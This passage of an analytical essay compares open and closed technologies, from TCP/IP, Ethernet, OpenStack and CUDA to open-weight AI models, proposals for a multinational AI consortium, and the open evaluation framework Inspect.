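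TCP/IP was also cheaper to adopt. Anyone could download its specifications for free, whereas ISO sold paper copies of its own. An IBM engineer in France described TCP/IP to IEEE Spectrum as "free, available, you just have to load it". The cost of the documents was small for a computer maker but mattered more to students. The larger saving came from the software, which Berkeley had already written and released.

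Maathuis and Smit compared how technical magazines of the time assessed TCP/IP and OSI. They concluded that TCP/IP was better in many respects when buyers had to choose, so the case does not support the claim that markets get stuck with inferior technology. OSI had the better file-transfer protocol, and its developers paid more attention to security, but it was slower and often unavailable. In *OSI*, Chiappa (2013), who lived through the contest, puts more weight on TCP/IP's head start and the resulting network effect. The two explanations are hard to separate because TCP/IP became reliable partly through years of use.

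TCP/IP's history after it won is clearer evidence of lock-in. By 1992, its engineers knew that the internet would run out of addresses. They rejected an OSI protocol as the replacement and defined their own, IPv6, in 1996. In 2013, IPv6 carried only about 1% of internet traffic. TCP/IP's developers could not quickly move its users to a new version, even though they agreed that one was necessary.

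TCP/IP is now the universal standard for the internet, and a few parts of OSI, such as its directory system, are still used within it. No company owns TCP/IP, so the revenue went to companies that sold network equipment and internet services.

### Ethernet and the value of many suppliers

Ethernet connects computers within a building. Xerox invented it in 1973 and published a specification in 1980 with Intel and the computer maker DEC. Xerox licensed its patents for a small fixed fee, so many companies could make compatible equipment. IBM launched a rival, token ring, in 1985. Computers on a token ring took turns sending data, whereas early Ethernet let any computer send when the cable was quiet, and computers had to resend data if their transmissions collided. Token ring was therefore more predictable on a busy network.

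Token ring, like Ethernet, was a published standard, but IBM dominated its market. Ethernet had dozens of suppliers competing on price, and from 1990 it had a standard for cheap telephone-style wiring. By the mid-1990s, a token ring card cost several times as much as an Ethernet card. If the cards were $250 and $60, an office with 200 computers would pay $50,000 for token ring and $12,000 for Ethernet. Ethernet also became faster when its suppliers agreed on a standard for 100 megabits per second in 1995. Token ring ran at 16 megabits per second then, and its own 100-megabit standard came about three years later, too late to save it.

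Ethernet later faced a stronger rival, InfiniBand, in the networks that connect AI chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, and one delayed message can hold up all of them. InfiniBand was designed for supercomputers and loses almost no data in transit. A group of computer companies wrote the InfiniBand specification, which other firms may implement, but Nvidia became the dominant supplier when it bought the network company Mellanox in 2020.

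In late 2023, InfiniBand had more than 80% of the market for these "back-end" networks, according to the research firm Dell'Oro, quoted in Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *Analyst* (2025). Two years later, Ethernet had more than two-thirds of sales of switches, the devices that direct data between machines, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet More Than Doubles Size of InfiniBand as the Leading Fabric* (2026). It had also overtaken InfiniBand in number of ports, the sockets that cables plug into, as reported in IEEE ComSoc's *Ethernet gains on InfiniBand in data center connectivity market* (2026).

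Like Unix and Symbian, InfiniBand lost share while its sales were still growing. Its sales more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, but Ethernet still took about two-thirds of the total (Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet Extends Lead in AI Scale-Out Networks Despite Strong InfiniBand Rebound* (2026)). Dell'Oro believes much of the InfiniBand demand came from customers upgrading existing clusters, which suggests that Ethernet, like Linux on servers, gains mainly from new installations.

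Falling prices don't explain Ethernet's recent gains as well as they explain its victory over token ring. Sales of Ethernet switches for data centres rose 61% to just over $10 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but Morgan (2026), in *As Goes AI Compute, So Goes Ethernet Networking*, attributes a fair part of the increase to more expensive components. Dell'Oro instead points to shortages, which make customers want several suppliers. If a company buys 100,000 AI chips for $30,000 each and expects them to last five years, the chips lose $50 million in value every month. Getting switches a month sooner from a second supplier is therefore worth $50 million, even if they are no cheaper.

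Ethernet's suppliers and largest customers also improved it. AMD, Broadcom, Cisco, Meta, Microsoft and others formed the Ultra Ethernet Consortium in 2023 to adapt Ethernet for AI networks, and published a first specification in 2025. Its goal was well defined because InfiniBand had already shown which features these networks need.

Nvidia responded by selling Ethernet as well. It became the revenue leader in data-centre Ethernet switches in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in *Nvidia GPU-network ecosystem tops data center Ethernet switches* (Liang, 2026). Ethernet is therefore displacing InfiniBand but not Nvidia, which sells both. The open standard still limits Nvidia's power over customers, because they can buy from Celestica, Arista or Cisco instead.

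Ethernet is now spreading to the very short, fast links that make a group of chips work almost like one. These links have mostly used proprietary technology such as Nvidia's NVLink. Dell'Oro Group's *AI Back-End Ethernet Sales More Than Double in 3Q2026* (2026) reports that Ethernet versions have entered volume production. Shipments of the newest Ethernet ports, which carry 1.6 terabits per second, passed one million in the third quarter of 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *全球AI後端乙太網路交換器3Q26銷售額倍增 1.6T出貨破百萬埠* (2026).

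### OpenStack: free code without a cloud

Amazon began renting out storage and computing power over the internet in 2006. Customers could start a server within minutes and pay by the hour. In 2010, the web hosting company Rackspace and NASA released OpenStack, free software for running a similar service. HP, IBM, Red Hat, Cisco and many others joined the project. Much like the companies behind Linux, they did not want to depend on another company, in this case Amazon.

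Amazon's customers were paying for buildings full of servers, the staff who kept them running, and the ability to rent more at short notice, not for software. A company that downloaded OpenStack still had to supply the servers, staff and spare capacity. Amazon also built much of its service on open-source programs, including Linux, so free code did not give its rivals an advantage.

The cost per server of running OpenStack depends heavily on a company's size. Suppose a company with 100 servers needs six engineers, each costing $150,000 a year. That adds $9,000 a year to the cost of each server. A company with 10,000 servers might need 30 engineers, adding only $450 per server. Both companies save on licence fees, but only the larger one has enough servers to spread out its operating costs and benefit overall.

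Each of OpenStack's backers also wanted features that suited its own products, and the project grew to dozens of components that users had to choose and fit together. A program written for one company's OpenStack cloud might need changes before it ran on another's. Competing companies also contributed to Linux, but Torvalds and his maintainers decided what went into a single kernel.

Amazon kept adding services and cut its prices dozens of times. NASA itself turned to commercial clouds in 2012. Rackspace began selling support for Amazon's cloud in 2015, HP closed its OpenStack public cloud in January 2016, and Cisco closed its own service a year later. In mid-2025, the research firm Synergy estimated that Amazon had about 30% of world spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%.

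OpenStack survived in organisations that wanted to run their own cloud and were large enough to do it well. Users include Walmart, China Mobile and the physics laboratory CERN. The foundation behind the project counted more than 40 million processor cores running OpenStack in 2022. Most of this use doesn't appear in cloud revenue figures, because these organisations run their clouds mainly for their own use.

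### CUDA: an owner who kept investing

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at once. GPUs were made for video games, but the same ability suits scientific work and AI. In 2007, Nvidia released CUDA, a free but proprietary system for programming its own chips to do such work. Apple proposed an open alternative, OpenCL, which the Khronos Group, an industry consortium, published in December 2008. AMD, Intel and Nvidia itself all supported it.

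An OpenCL program could run on any of these companies' chips, but it often ran slowly until a programmer tuned it for each one. Each chip maker wrote its own OpenCL software, and the quality varied. The consortium could publish a specification, but nobody was responsible for making the whole system work well.

Nvidia was responsible for CUDA and expected to recover its spending on it through chip sales. It supplied debugging tools, university courses and libraries of ready-made code for common calculations. In 2012, researchers in Toronto used CUDA to train a neural network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and interest in neural networks grew quickly. Two years later, Nvidia released cuDNN, a library for neural networks. Developers built AI software on it, so new users got good performance without writing CUDA code.

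OpenCL lost its original sponsor in 2018, when Apple advised developers to move to Metal, Apple's own system. In 2020, the consortium that maintains OpenCL made most of the features added since 2011 optional, because some chip makers had never supported them. OpenCL still runs on many phones and in some image-editing programs, but it was never widely used to train AI models.

No reliable figures compare the use of CUDA and OpenCL, but data-centre revenue gives an idea of Nvidia's lead. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $89 billion in the quarter reported in Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks*. AMD, its main rival in GPUs, took in a record $8.5 billion from data centres in the third quarter of 2026, according to Kovar's (2026) *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*. Both figures include other products, such as AMD's CPUs and Nvidia's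 network equipment, and the gap also reflects differences in the chips and in how many each company could get made.

AMD's current answer to CUDA is ROCm, which is mostly open source. It includes HIP, a close copy of CUDA's commands, and a converter that automatically translates much of a CUDA program's source code. Translating compiled programs would be easier, but it carries a legal risk because Nvidia's licence forbids users to reverse-engineer the output of CUDA's tools to run it on other companies' chips.

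Other software makes the choice of chip less important. Most AI researchers write their programs in PyTorch, an open-source framework that Meta developed and handed to a foundation in 2022. PyTorch uses CUDA, ROCm or another system to do the calculations. OpenAI's Triton, also open source, lets programmers write fast GPU code without using CUDA directly. Intel, Google, Arm and others have tried the consortium approach again with the UXL Foundation, formed in 2023. In August 2025, the Chinese company Huawei said it would open-source CANN, its equivalent of CUDA.

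The most serious competition comes from very large customers, for whom switching costs matter least. Suppose rival chips do the same work for 20% less, but a customer must spend $6 million rewriting and testing its software. A laboratory that spends $5 million a year on chips would save $1 million a year and recover the cost in six years. A company that spends $2 billion a year would recover it within a week.

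In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy enough AMD chips to use six gigawatts of power, and Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Google keeps its TPU designs private. So even if CUDA loses much of its hold on AI, another closed technology may gain as much as an open one.

### The cases side by side

The table compares these contests with the earlier ones. A backer is a company, coalition or government with money and a reason to want the open or joint technology to spread. A target is mature if the rival's main functions were settled enough for a newcomer to know what to build. A product is complete if its intended users could get everything they needed to use it. The last three columns give the result for the open or joint side.

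| Contest | Funded backer | Cheap switching | Mature target | Complete product | Incumbent's response | Use | Revenue | Leading edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux and Unix, servers | Yes, makers of complements | Yes | Yes | Yes, first for web servers | Some Unix makers joined Linux | Won | Partial | Won |
| Linux and Windows, desktops | Weak | No | Yes | No, too few applications | Discounts | Lost | Lost | Lost |
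| Android and older phone systems | Yes, Google | For first-time buyers | No | Yes, with closed apps | Late | Won | Partial, much went to Google | Shared with Apple |
| Other open phone systems | Yes, but Nokia and others left | For early buyers | No | No, too few apps | Strong | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Airbus and Boeing (closed products) | Yes, governments | Mostly | Yes | Yes | New models | Ahead in deliveries | Large share | Shared |
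| Unidata and IBM | Yes, until France left | No | No | No | Little needed | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| TCP/IP and OSI (both open) | Yes, US agencies | Yes | No, OSI was unfinished | Yes | Official mandates for OSI | Won | Went to equipment makers | Won |
| Ethernet and token ring | Yes, many suppliers | For new networks | Yes | Yes | Faster version, too late | Won | Won | Won |
| Ethernet and InfiniBand | Yes, suppliers and cloud companies | For new clusters | Mostly | Yes | Nvidia sells both | Ahead | About two-thirds of switch sales | Contested |
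| OpenStack and Amazon | Yes, but several left | No | No | No | New services, lower prices | Lost, except in private clouds | Lost | Lost |
| OpenCL and CUDA | Yes, but Apple left | No | No | No | Constant investment | Lost in AI | Lost | Lost |

Having a complete product best distinguishes the technologies that won or shared the market from those that lost. All six that won or shared it had one, and none of the five that lost did. The losing technologies usually lacked a complement, such as phone apps, office software, data centres or libraries, rather than part of the open technology itself. Android had the same kind of open core as its failed rivals, but Google completed the product with closed apps.

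Easy switching comes close to explaining which open technologies won. It helped every winner with at least some customers, often because the market was growing and new buyers had nothing to replace. But the other open phone systems could also appeal to first-time buyers, and they still lost.

The table shows funded backers for both winning and losing technologies. Among the losers, only desktop Linux clearly lacked one. The winners' backers mostly stayed, whereas Nokia, the French government, HP and Apple withdrew from technologies that lost. Openness and low prices were also found in both groups, and Airbus succeeded with neither an open design nor a free product. A response from the incumbent did not decide the outcome either, though Amazon and Nvidia responded early and kept going, while IBM introduced its faster token ring after most customers had chosen Ethernet.

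Having a mature technology to aim for helped Linux, Airbus and Ethernet reach the leading edge, because they could copy what worked before trying to improve on it. Android and TCP/IP succeeded without one. Of the outcomes, revenue was the least likely to follow from wide use. Companies backing the open technology earned most of the revenue only where they sold it as equipment, as they do with Ethernet.

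### What the comparison cannot show

If completeness had nothing to do with success, the chance of it matching all eleven results would be 1 in 462. That figure is not meaningful here, because the cases are not a random sample and nobody judged each product before knowing the result. These contests are famous because of how they ended, and it is easy to see a failed product as incomplete afterwards.

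Studying only famous winners can also make a common condition seem to cause success. Suppose 100 open projects had a funded backer, easy switching and a complete product, and six succeeded. A table of only those six would show all three conditions in every case, even though 94% of the projects that met them failed. Nobody has a list of all the open technologies that companies tried and abandoned.

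Some of the apparent causes may be effects. Developers write applications for a system they expect to win, so its completeness is partly a result of its success. Backers also leave when a project is failing. Apple's departure hurt OpenCL, but OpenCL was already well behind CUDA in AI by 2018.

Several entries could reasonably be different. Most companies had not yet moved to Amazon's cloud in 2010, so choosing OpenStack was arguably as easy for them as choosing Linux was for a new website. Linux on servers lacked commercial applications for years, so in 1999 it could count as complete for a web host but not for a bank. The two Ethernet contests share companies and technology, as do the four involving Linux or phones, so the contests within each group are not really separate tests.

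Specialists in standards contests have not settled these questions either. Van de Kaa (2014) notes that earlier studies identified many factors behind success, but that it remains unclear which are key and how they relate. In *Why Then Did the X.400 E-mail Standard Fail?*, Jakobs argues that neither the usual explanations for standards contests nor two popular accounts of why the internet beat OSI can explain the failure of OSI's e-mail system.

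The cases are more useful for ruling out simple rules, because one clear counterexample is enough no matter how it was chosen. OpenStack lost despite having free code and rich backers, so these don't guarantee success. OSI had official mandates but lost to a standard with working software. Android won in a market that was still changing quickly, so an open technology doesn't always need a mature target to copy.

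## Open-weight models and closed AI labs

Open-weight models gained users quickly in 2026, but closed labs still collected most of the money. AI models differ from most technologies in the earlier contests. Their network effects are weaker than they were for phones or office software, and many customers can switch models within minutes. A leading model also costs far more to develop than the first versions of Linux did, and it goes out of date much faster than an airliner.

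### Weak network effects

People who use an AI model gain little directly from other people using it, whereas a fax machine is useless unless others have one too. If a model summarises a contract, the summary is ordinary text that colleagues can read whichever model they use.

There are some indirect network effects. Programmers write tools for popular models, and hosting companies adapt their software to run those models faster. Developers also train popular open-weight models further for particular jobs and publish the results. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracks these derivative models and downloads on the website Hugging Face. But routing services such as OpenRouter act like converters by giving a tool one interface to hundreds of models.

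Market shares have also changed too quickly for network effects to be strong. Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps, runs a routing service called AI Gateway. According to its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), Google's share of tokens on AI Gateway fell from nearly 40% in April 2026 to 11% in July. The share of DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that publishes its models' weights, rose from less than 1% to about 25%.

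In the illustrative tipping model, use of open-weight models can rise steeply without the market tipping. With t = 1 and a weak network effect (g = 0.1), their share rises from 22% to 61% if they go from worse value (d = −0.5) to slightly better value (d = 0.2) than closed models. It would fall back to 22% if closed labs restored their advantage, so a steep rise in use doesn't guarantee that open-weight models will keep their users.

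### Learning from users

A product can also improve because people use it. Linux users can repair faults in its code, but nobody can repair a model by reading its billions of weights and correcting the faulty ones. Users can train an open-weight model further, but others benefit only if those users publish the result.

If a company runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the model's developer never sees where it failed. A closed lab handles every request itself, so it can learn from failures as far as its privacy terms allow. Each user may therefore help improve a closed model more than an open one. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat suggested the reverse about Linux.

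Open developers can make up for having less usage data in two ways. They sell access to their own models, so they see some requests too. They can also train a model on a closed model's answers (distillation). Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, warns that followers would lose this second option if closed labs stopped selling their best models. So far, Chinese labs such as Moonshot and Z.ai have come within months of the leaders with far fewer users, so usage data have not given closed labs a decisive advantage.

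### Switching and multi-homing

Vercel says that changing models on its gateway takes one line of code. Among the thousands of teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July 2026, three in five moved at least a quarter of their use to different models. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models on the gateway have a half-life of six weeks.

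Switching is harder when a chatbot has stored a user's preferences and past projects, which a rival chatbot can't read. It is also harder for a company that has written long instructions to suit one model, connected that model to internal databases and signed a yearly contract.

Suppose a company pays $5,000 a month for a closed model and could pay $800 for an open one. If testing and adapting the open model costs $50,000, the company needs a year to recover the cost, and by then both models will be out of date. As with CUDA, very large customers would recover the cost much sooner.

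Customers can also use both open and closed models. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) reports that the smallest apps mostly use a single model, while most apps with more than a million requests use 11 or more. Customers can send easy work to a cheap model and difficult work to an expensive one. An open model can therefore process most of the tokens without closed labs losing any customers.

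The suspension of Claude Fable 5 shows how hard it is to measure customer loyalty. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, suspended the model on 12 June 2026 to comply with a US export-control directive and restored access on 1 July. Vercel reports that daily use returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but that nine in ten of the teams using the model in July were new to it. The model had been available for only a few days before the suspension, so the high share of new teams doesn't mean that the original customers had left.

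### What a free model costs

Anyone can download Moonshot's Kimi K3, but running it takes at least eight machines with eight GPUs each, according to NeuronFeed (2026), which summarises a report by Mozilla. If each GPU rents for $3 an hour, that comes to about $138,000 a month. Most companies would do better to pay a hosting company by the token.

Open weights let customers choose which company hosts a model. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) counted 16 companies selling access to DeepSeek-V3 through OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5. Competition among hosts keeps prices close to the cost of running the model.

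This leaves little to pay for developing an open model. In summer 2025, customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, weighted by use. Suppose that running either kind costs $0.20 per million tokens and developing a new model costs $1 billion. A closed lab would recover the $1 billion after about 600 trillion tokens. An open developer would need about 33,000 trillion, even if it hosted every copy itself. For comparison, OpenRouter handled 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November 2026, according to its *State of AI, 2026* (2026).

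The models of competition between Windows and Linux left out this fixed investment. Publicly quoted costs can also understate it. Leicht points out that the few million dollars often quoted for Chinese models cover only the final training run, not the earlier experiments or the AI agents that help with the research.

Some open developers have begun to charge more. Vercel reports that in July 2026, Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. Tunguz (2026) estimates that the median leading open-weight model that month was only about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, although DeepSeek's cheapest model was about 90% cheaper.

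### Share of use

Open-weight models accounted for roughly a third of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025 and 69.1% in Tunguz's mid-2026 snapshot. He warns that they are still a small part of total use.

A routing service overstates open-weight models' share because many large companies buy directly from closed labs. OpenRouter also leaves out subscriptions to chatbots such as ChatGPT. If open-weight models had 69% of the tokens in OpenRouter's 1% of the market and 20% everywhere else, their overall share would be 20.5%. OpenRouter also can't count models that companies run on their own machines, which pushes its estimate of the open-weight share down.

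Token counts also give agents a lot of weight. An agent may call a model hundreds of times for one job and reread its earlier work each time. If a person's question uses 500 tokens and an agent makes 100 calls of 50,000 tokens each, the agent's job counts as much as 10,000 questions. OpenRouter reports that agents sent 79% of its tokens in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025.

Other services show the same trend at different levels. In October, heise online (2026) reported that open-weight models had passed 70% of tokens on Vercel's gateway. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that their share among business customers of Databricks, a data software company, rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. The Databricks figure is probably a better guide to large companies, but neither service represents the whole market.

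### Share of revenue

The table shows open-weight models' share of tokens and spending on Vercel's gateway in 2026. The figures up to July come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). The August figures come from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026).

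| | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

Vercel calculates spending from list prices, so the figures don't reflect discounts. Until at least July, it counted only four labs that serve their own open-weight models, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, which left out open-weight models from companies such as Alibaba.

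Closed labs lost share while their sales were still growing, as Unix and Symbian had. Total spending on the gateway rose by 37% in July. Based on the shares in the table, spending on everything except the four open-weight labs rose by about 30%. Anthropic took 65% of spending with 30% of the tokens. Both trends can continue as long as customers keep finding new work for AI, but closed labs would start to lose revenue if that growth slowed.

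People sometimes present figures from a single routing service as if they covered the whole market. Mozilla states that open models account for roughly a third of real-world AI use but only 4% of the revenue. Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, says that Mozilla's report draws on OpenRouter's data. The 4% matches Nagle and Yue's estimate for mid-2025, when open models had only 21% of OpenRouter's tokens. If Mozilla took the figure from that estimate, it has paired revenue from one period with use from another.

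### Why customers paid more for closed models

Nagle, who is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, and Yue tried to measure how far price and quality explain which models customers choose. They collected daily data from OpenRouter from May to September 2025 and matched each model with its test results. On average, open models cost 16% as much as closed ones and scored 90% as high on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Yet they accounted for only about a fifth of the tokens.

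Nagle and Yue then compared models with similar prices and test scores. Open models were used 63% to 88% less than comparable closed ones, depending on the version of the analysis. The difference was not statistically significant in versions that let the relationship between test scores and use differ for open and closed models. Nagle and Yue present the difference as a correlation, not as the effect of openness.

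Alibaba's open model Qwen 235B, for example, cost $0.18 per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cost $2.00. Qwen also scored higher on science questions (75% against 67%) and on programming (52% against 46%). Customers still used GPT-4.1 far more.

Nagle and Yue simulated moving every customer of a closed model to an open one that was both cheaper and better on the tests, wherever one existed. In the simulation, the prices customers paid fell by about 70%. If the rest of the market had behaved like OpenRouter, customers worldwide would have saved about $24.8 billion in 2025.

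The simulation probably overstates what customers were giving up. A company that pays eleven times as much may know that the cheaper model makes costly mistakes that the tests don't measure. It may also want a supplier it can hold responsible. Nagle and Yue acknowledge these possibilities and note that customers could have made some of the savings by moving to newer closed models. In the opposite simulation, removing all open models would have raised total spending by only 1.0% to 3.5%, so open models were saving customers little in 2025.

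Evidence from 2026 suggests that quality had been part of the problem. Most of the extra spending on open-weight models in July went to Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, which their developers designed for long agent tasks. Customers paid much more for these models than for DeepSeek's, so many buyers were willing to use a Chinese open-weight model once it could do the work.

### The leading edge

Open models now catch up with closed ones faster. Nagle and Yue measured how long the best open model took to match the best closed model's score on GPQA. The average lag fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks in the first half of 2025.

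In July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index of many tests, four points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, according to NeuronFeed. This was the smallest gap on record, but the gap was wider on harder work. When experts graded professional tasks, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on a chess-style rating, meaning they would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents, Carey reports 83.4% for GPT-5.5 and 67.9% for the best open model.

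Open models follow closed ones after only a short delay, but they don't control the leading edge. Tunguz describes a repeating cycle in which closed labs pull ahead and open ones catch up, and observes that open models have never taken a clear lead. Closed models are still what open ones have to match, as Unix was for Linux before companies moved their newest work to Linux.

Companies outside China also release large open-weight models. According to Tunguz, the American company Thinking Machines released the 975-billion-parameter Inkling on 15 July 2026, a day before Moonshot launched the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. The French company Mistral also publishes the weights of some of its models.

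### Who pays for open weights

Companies developed all the heavily used open models in Nagle and Yue's data. Nagle and Yue are puzzled that companies give away something so expensive, and leave the reasons to later research.

The earlier cases suggest some likely reasons why companies release open-weight models. Alibaba rents out computers and Nvidia sells chips, so both gain when more people run models. For them, an open-weight model is a complement, as Linux was for IBM. Moonshot and Z.ai sell access to the models themselves, and a developer can keep that business to itself for a while by releasing the weights later. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July, so other hosts had to wait eleven days to offer it.

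If a funder stops supporting a model, customers keep the weights they have already downloaded. This is better protection than Symbian's users had when Nokia withdrew the source code. But a model without a successor loses its users quickly. If its use halved every six weeks, about 6% would remain after 24 weeks. Customers would have to move to a model from another developer, and several companies currently offer one.

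Losing access to chips could affect several open developers at once, because many of the leading ones are Chinese. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Leicht observes that the current administration has been reluctant to cut off supplies, partly because that would push Chinese companies to develop better chips of their own. If it cut them off anyway, the gap with closed labs would probably widen, unless developers elsewhere took over.

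### An "Airbus for AI"

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries such as Canada, France, Germany, Japan and Britain develop leading models together. A joint company would train the base models and offer them through a single interface. An organisation in each country would adapt them to local languages and run them in local data centres.

One part of the proposal is already out of date. Private companies released several very large open-weight models in 2026, so the consortium would now compete with these as well as with closed labs. In August 2025, Tan and colleagues had expected an opening in the market because most private companies were giving up on training large models from scratch.

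Other groups have similar plans. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues argue in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) that mid-sized economies could build competitive models if they pooled their computers, data and researchers. The AI Alliance, which includes IBM, is planning a shared model called Project Tapestry. Members would train it further on their own data and send back changes to the weights instead of the data. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026), about 30 people met in Paris in May 2026 to plan the project. They still had to choose a starting model, raise money and decide how to govern the project.

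### Money and time

Tan and colleagues estimate that ten people could build a first product from existing open models in three months, with about $150,000 of computing time. This would show whether the partners can work together, but it would not produce a leading model. They think a typical public investment of $30 million in a model, or $500 million in a data centre, is too small to compete.

Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, estimates that reaching the leading edge would cost about $500 billion over four years. The table gives his figures in billions of dollars.

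| | Cost |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to keep public support, such as energy subsidies | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying parts of existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting computers until the data centres open | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to other companies' AI agents | 3 |

Leicht warns that his chip and data-centre figures could be off by a lot, but he expects the order of magnitude to be right. Even half the total would be more than ten times the $22 billion of launch aid that Airbus had received by 2018, before adjusting for inflation.

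Abecassis and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that the computers these countries have, plan or could soon get would probably be enough for the next few years, although keeping up would take significantly more investment. By their own figures, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power and China 15%. If all the other countries pooled their computers, they would have less than a seventh of the United States' computing power, and they already use many of those computers for other work.

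Patient funding also helps less when products age quickly. Airbus could sell one design for decades, whereas Tan and colleagues note that AI companies release new models every few months. If a model costs $1 billion to develop and its weekly profit halves every six weeks, it has to earn about $110 million in its first week to recover that cost. Business customers may well switch less often than Vercel's, which would slow the decline and make the cost easier to recover. But the consortium would still have to pay for the next model soon after finishing the first.

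Leicht thinks the project might deploy a leading model within two years, but that the model would help for only about three months without a business to pay for successors. The project would also depend on American chips, which the US government could withhold. He suggests the coalition threaten to restrict exports of chip-making machines in return, though he admits this would be very risky.

### Customers and decisions

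Airbus sold to a small number of airlines, many of them close to governments. AI companies sell to hundreds of millions of people and many businesses, so governments can't guarantee demand as easily, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. Governments can still buy for their own offices, and Social Europe's *Why Europe Needs Its Own AI Infrastructure* recommends that they commit to doing so. This would bring the consortium revenue, but not necessarily users. American agencies, for example, never opened much of the OSI software they had to buy.

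Leicht goes further and suggests that governments may have to push private companies to use the consortium's models. He admits that this would hurt the companies if the models were worse. Orders from customers who are free to choose would be a better test of the models, as Eastern's order was for the A300.

The consortium also needs a product that these customers want. Tan and colleagues criticise publicly funded laboratories for producing models that nobody uses. The A300 filled a gap between existing planes. Abecassis and colleagues identify a possible gap in AI, arguing that high-value industries won't use AI widely until they control the tools and trust them to be reliable. Closed labs could try to sell reliability too, but they can't give customers the same control without releasing their weights.

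Decision-making would be harder to organise in a consortium than at a single company. Tan and colleagues want the consortium to act as quickly as one lab, so they suggest starting with four labs instead of twenty and avoiding permanent national quotas. Leicht would give a small group of founders control of the technical work and leave relations with governments to separate officials. Both designs are meant to avoid the problem with the Europa rocket, whose joint organisation had little power over the national contractors.

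Partners may also leave, as France left Unidata. Leicht expects the United States to offer individual members better terms if they withdraw, so he wants them to commit most of their money and computers irreversibly. Tapestry would let members keep their own versions of the model, which nobody could take away, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay for the next shared model.

### Settling for second place

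A cheaper consortium could aim to stay a few months behind the leaders. Leicht objects that this would be useless whether or not the United States restricts access to the best models. If it does, a weaker model won't protect a country's economy or security. If it doesn't, the country can buy the best ones.

This leaves out short interruptions like the suspension of Claude Fable 5, when a slightly weaker model would have been much better than none. But countries can prepare for these without developing their own model. They can download existing open weights and run them in their own data centres, which costs far less than $500 billion. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) likewise advises such countries not to aim for complete self-sufficiency.

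A consortium with this smaller goal could win users in public services and earn some revenue from government contracts. But its members would still depend on other developers for the most capable models.

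## Who builds and uses open safety tools

Governments, non-profits and start-ups all write open safety tools, which cost far less to develop than leading AI models. Two closed labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, have also published tools based on methods they developed for their own models, and OpenAI has agreed to buy a company that makes an open safety tool. But outsiders with the same tools as a lab still can't run all the same tests, because they may lack access to the model, money for computing or staff to keep the software working.

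### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation framework is software that gives an AI model a set of tasks and marks the results. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, released an open framework called Inspect in May 2024 and now develops it with the non-profit Meridian Labs. According to the software index Ecosyste.ms, Inspect has the MIT licence, which allows companies to build it into private products.

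UK AISI's manual, *Inspect*, includes a small test of whether a model gives good computer-security advice. One question is how to store passwords for a login system. The reference answer is to use a strong hashing algorithm with salt, which scrambles each password so that a thief can't easily recover it.

The researcher first writes a short task file that specifies where to find the questions, what instructions to give the model and how to mark the answers. The researcher then starts the test with a single command that names the model. Inspect sends the questions to the model's developer through the researcher's own account and collects the responses. A correct answer can be worded in many ways, so Inspect uses an AI model to compare each response with the reference answer. If the tested model gets 45 of 60 questions right, it scores 75% with a standard error of about 5.6 percentage points,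 so a rival that scores 80% isn't clearly better.

Inspect saves the questions, answers, reference answers, scores and settings in a log. By default, the log goes into a folder on the researcher's own computer, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. If someone later corrects a score, Inspect keeps the original and can record who changed it and why.

Two labs could exchange task files and logs and repeat each other's tests without sharing their models' weights or account keys. They would also have to agree on a grader, because by default Inspect has the tested model mark its own answers. The log contains the questions and reference answers, so publishing the log of a secret test would reveal the test.

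### Who switched to Inspect

Some organisations gave up their own frameworks for Inspect, which is better evidence of use than a download count. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, wrote an open framework called Vivaria but now recommends Inspect for new projects.

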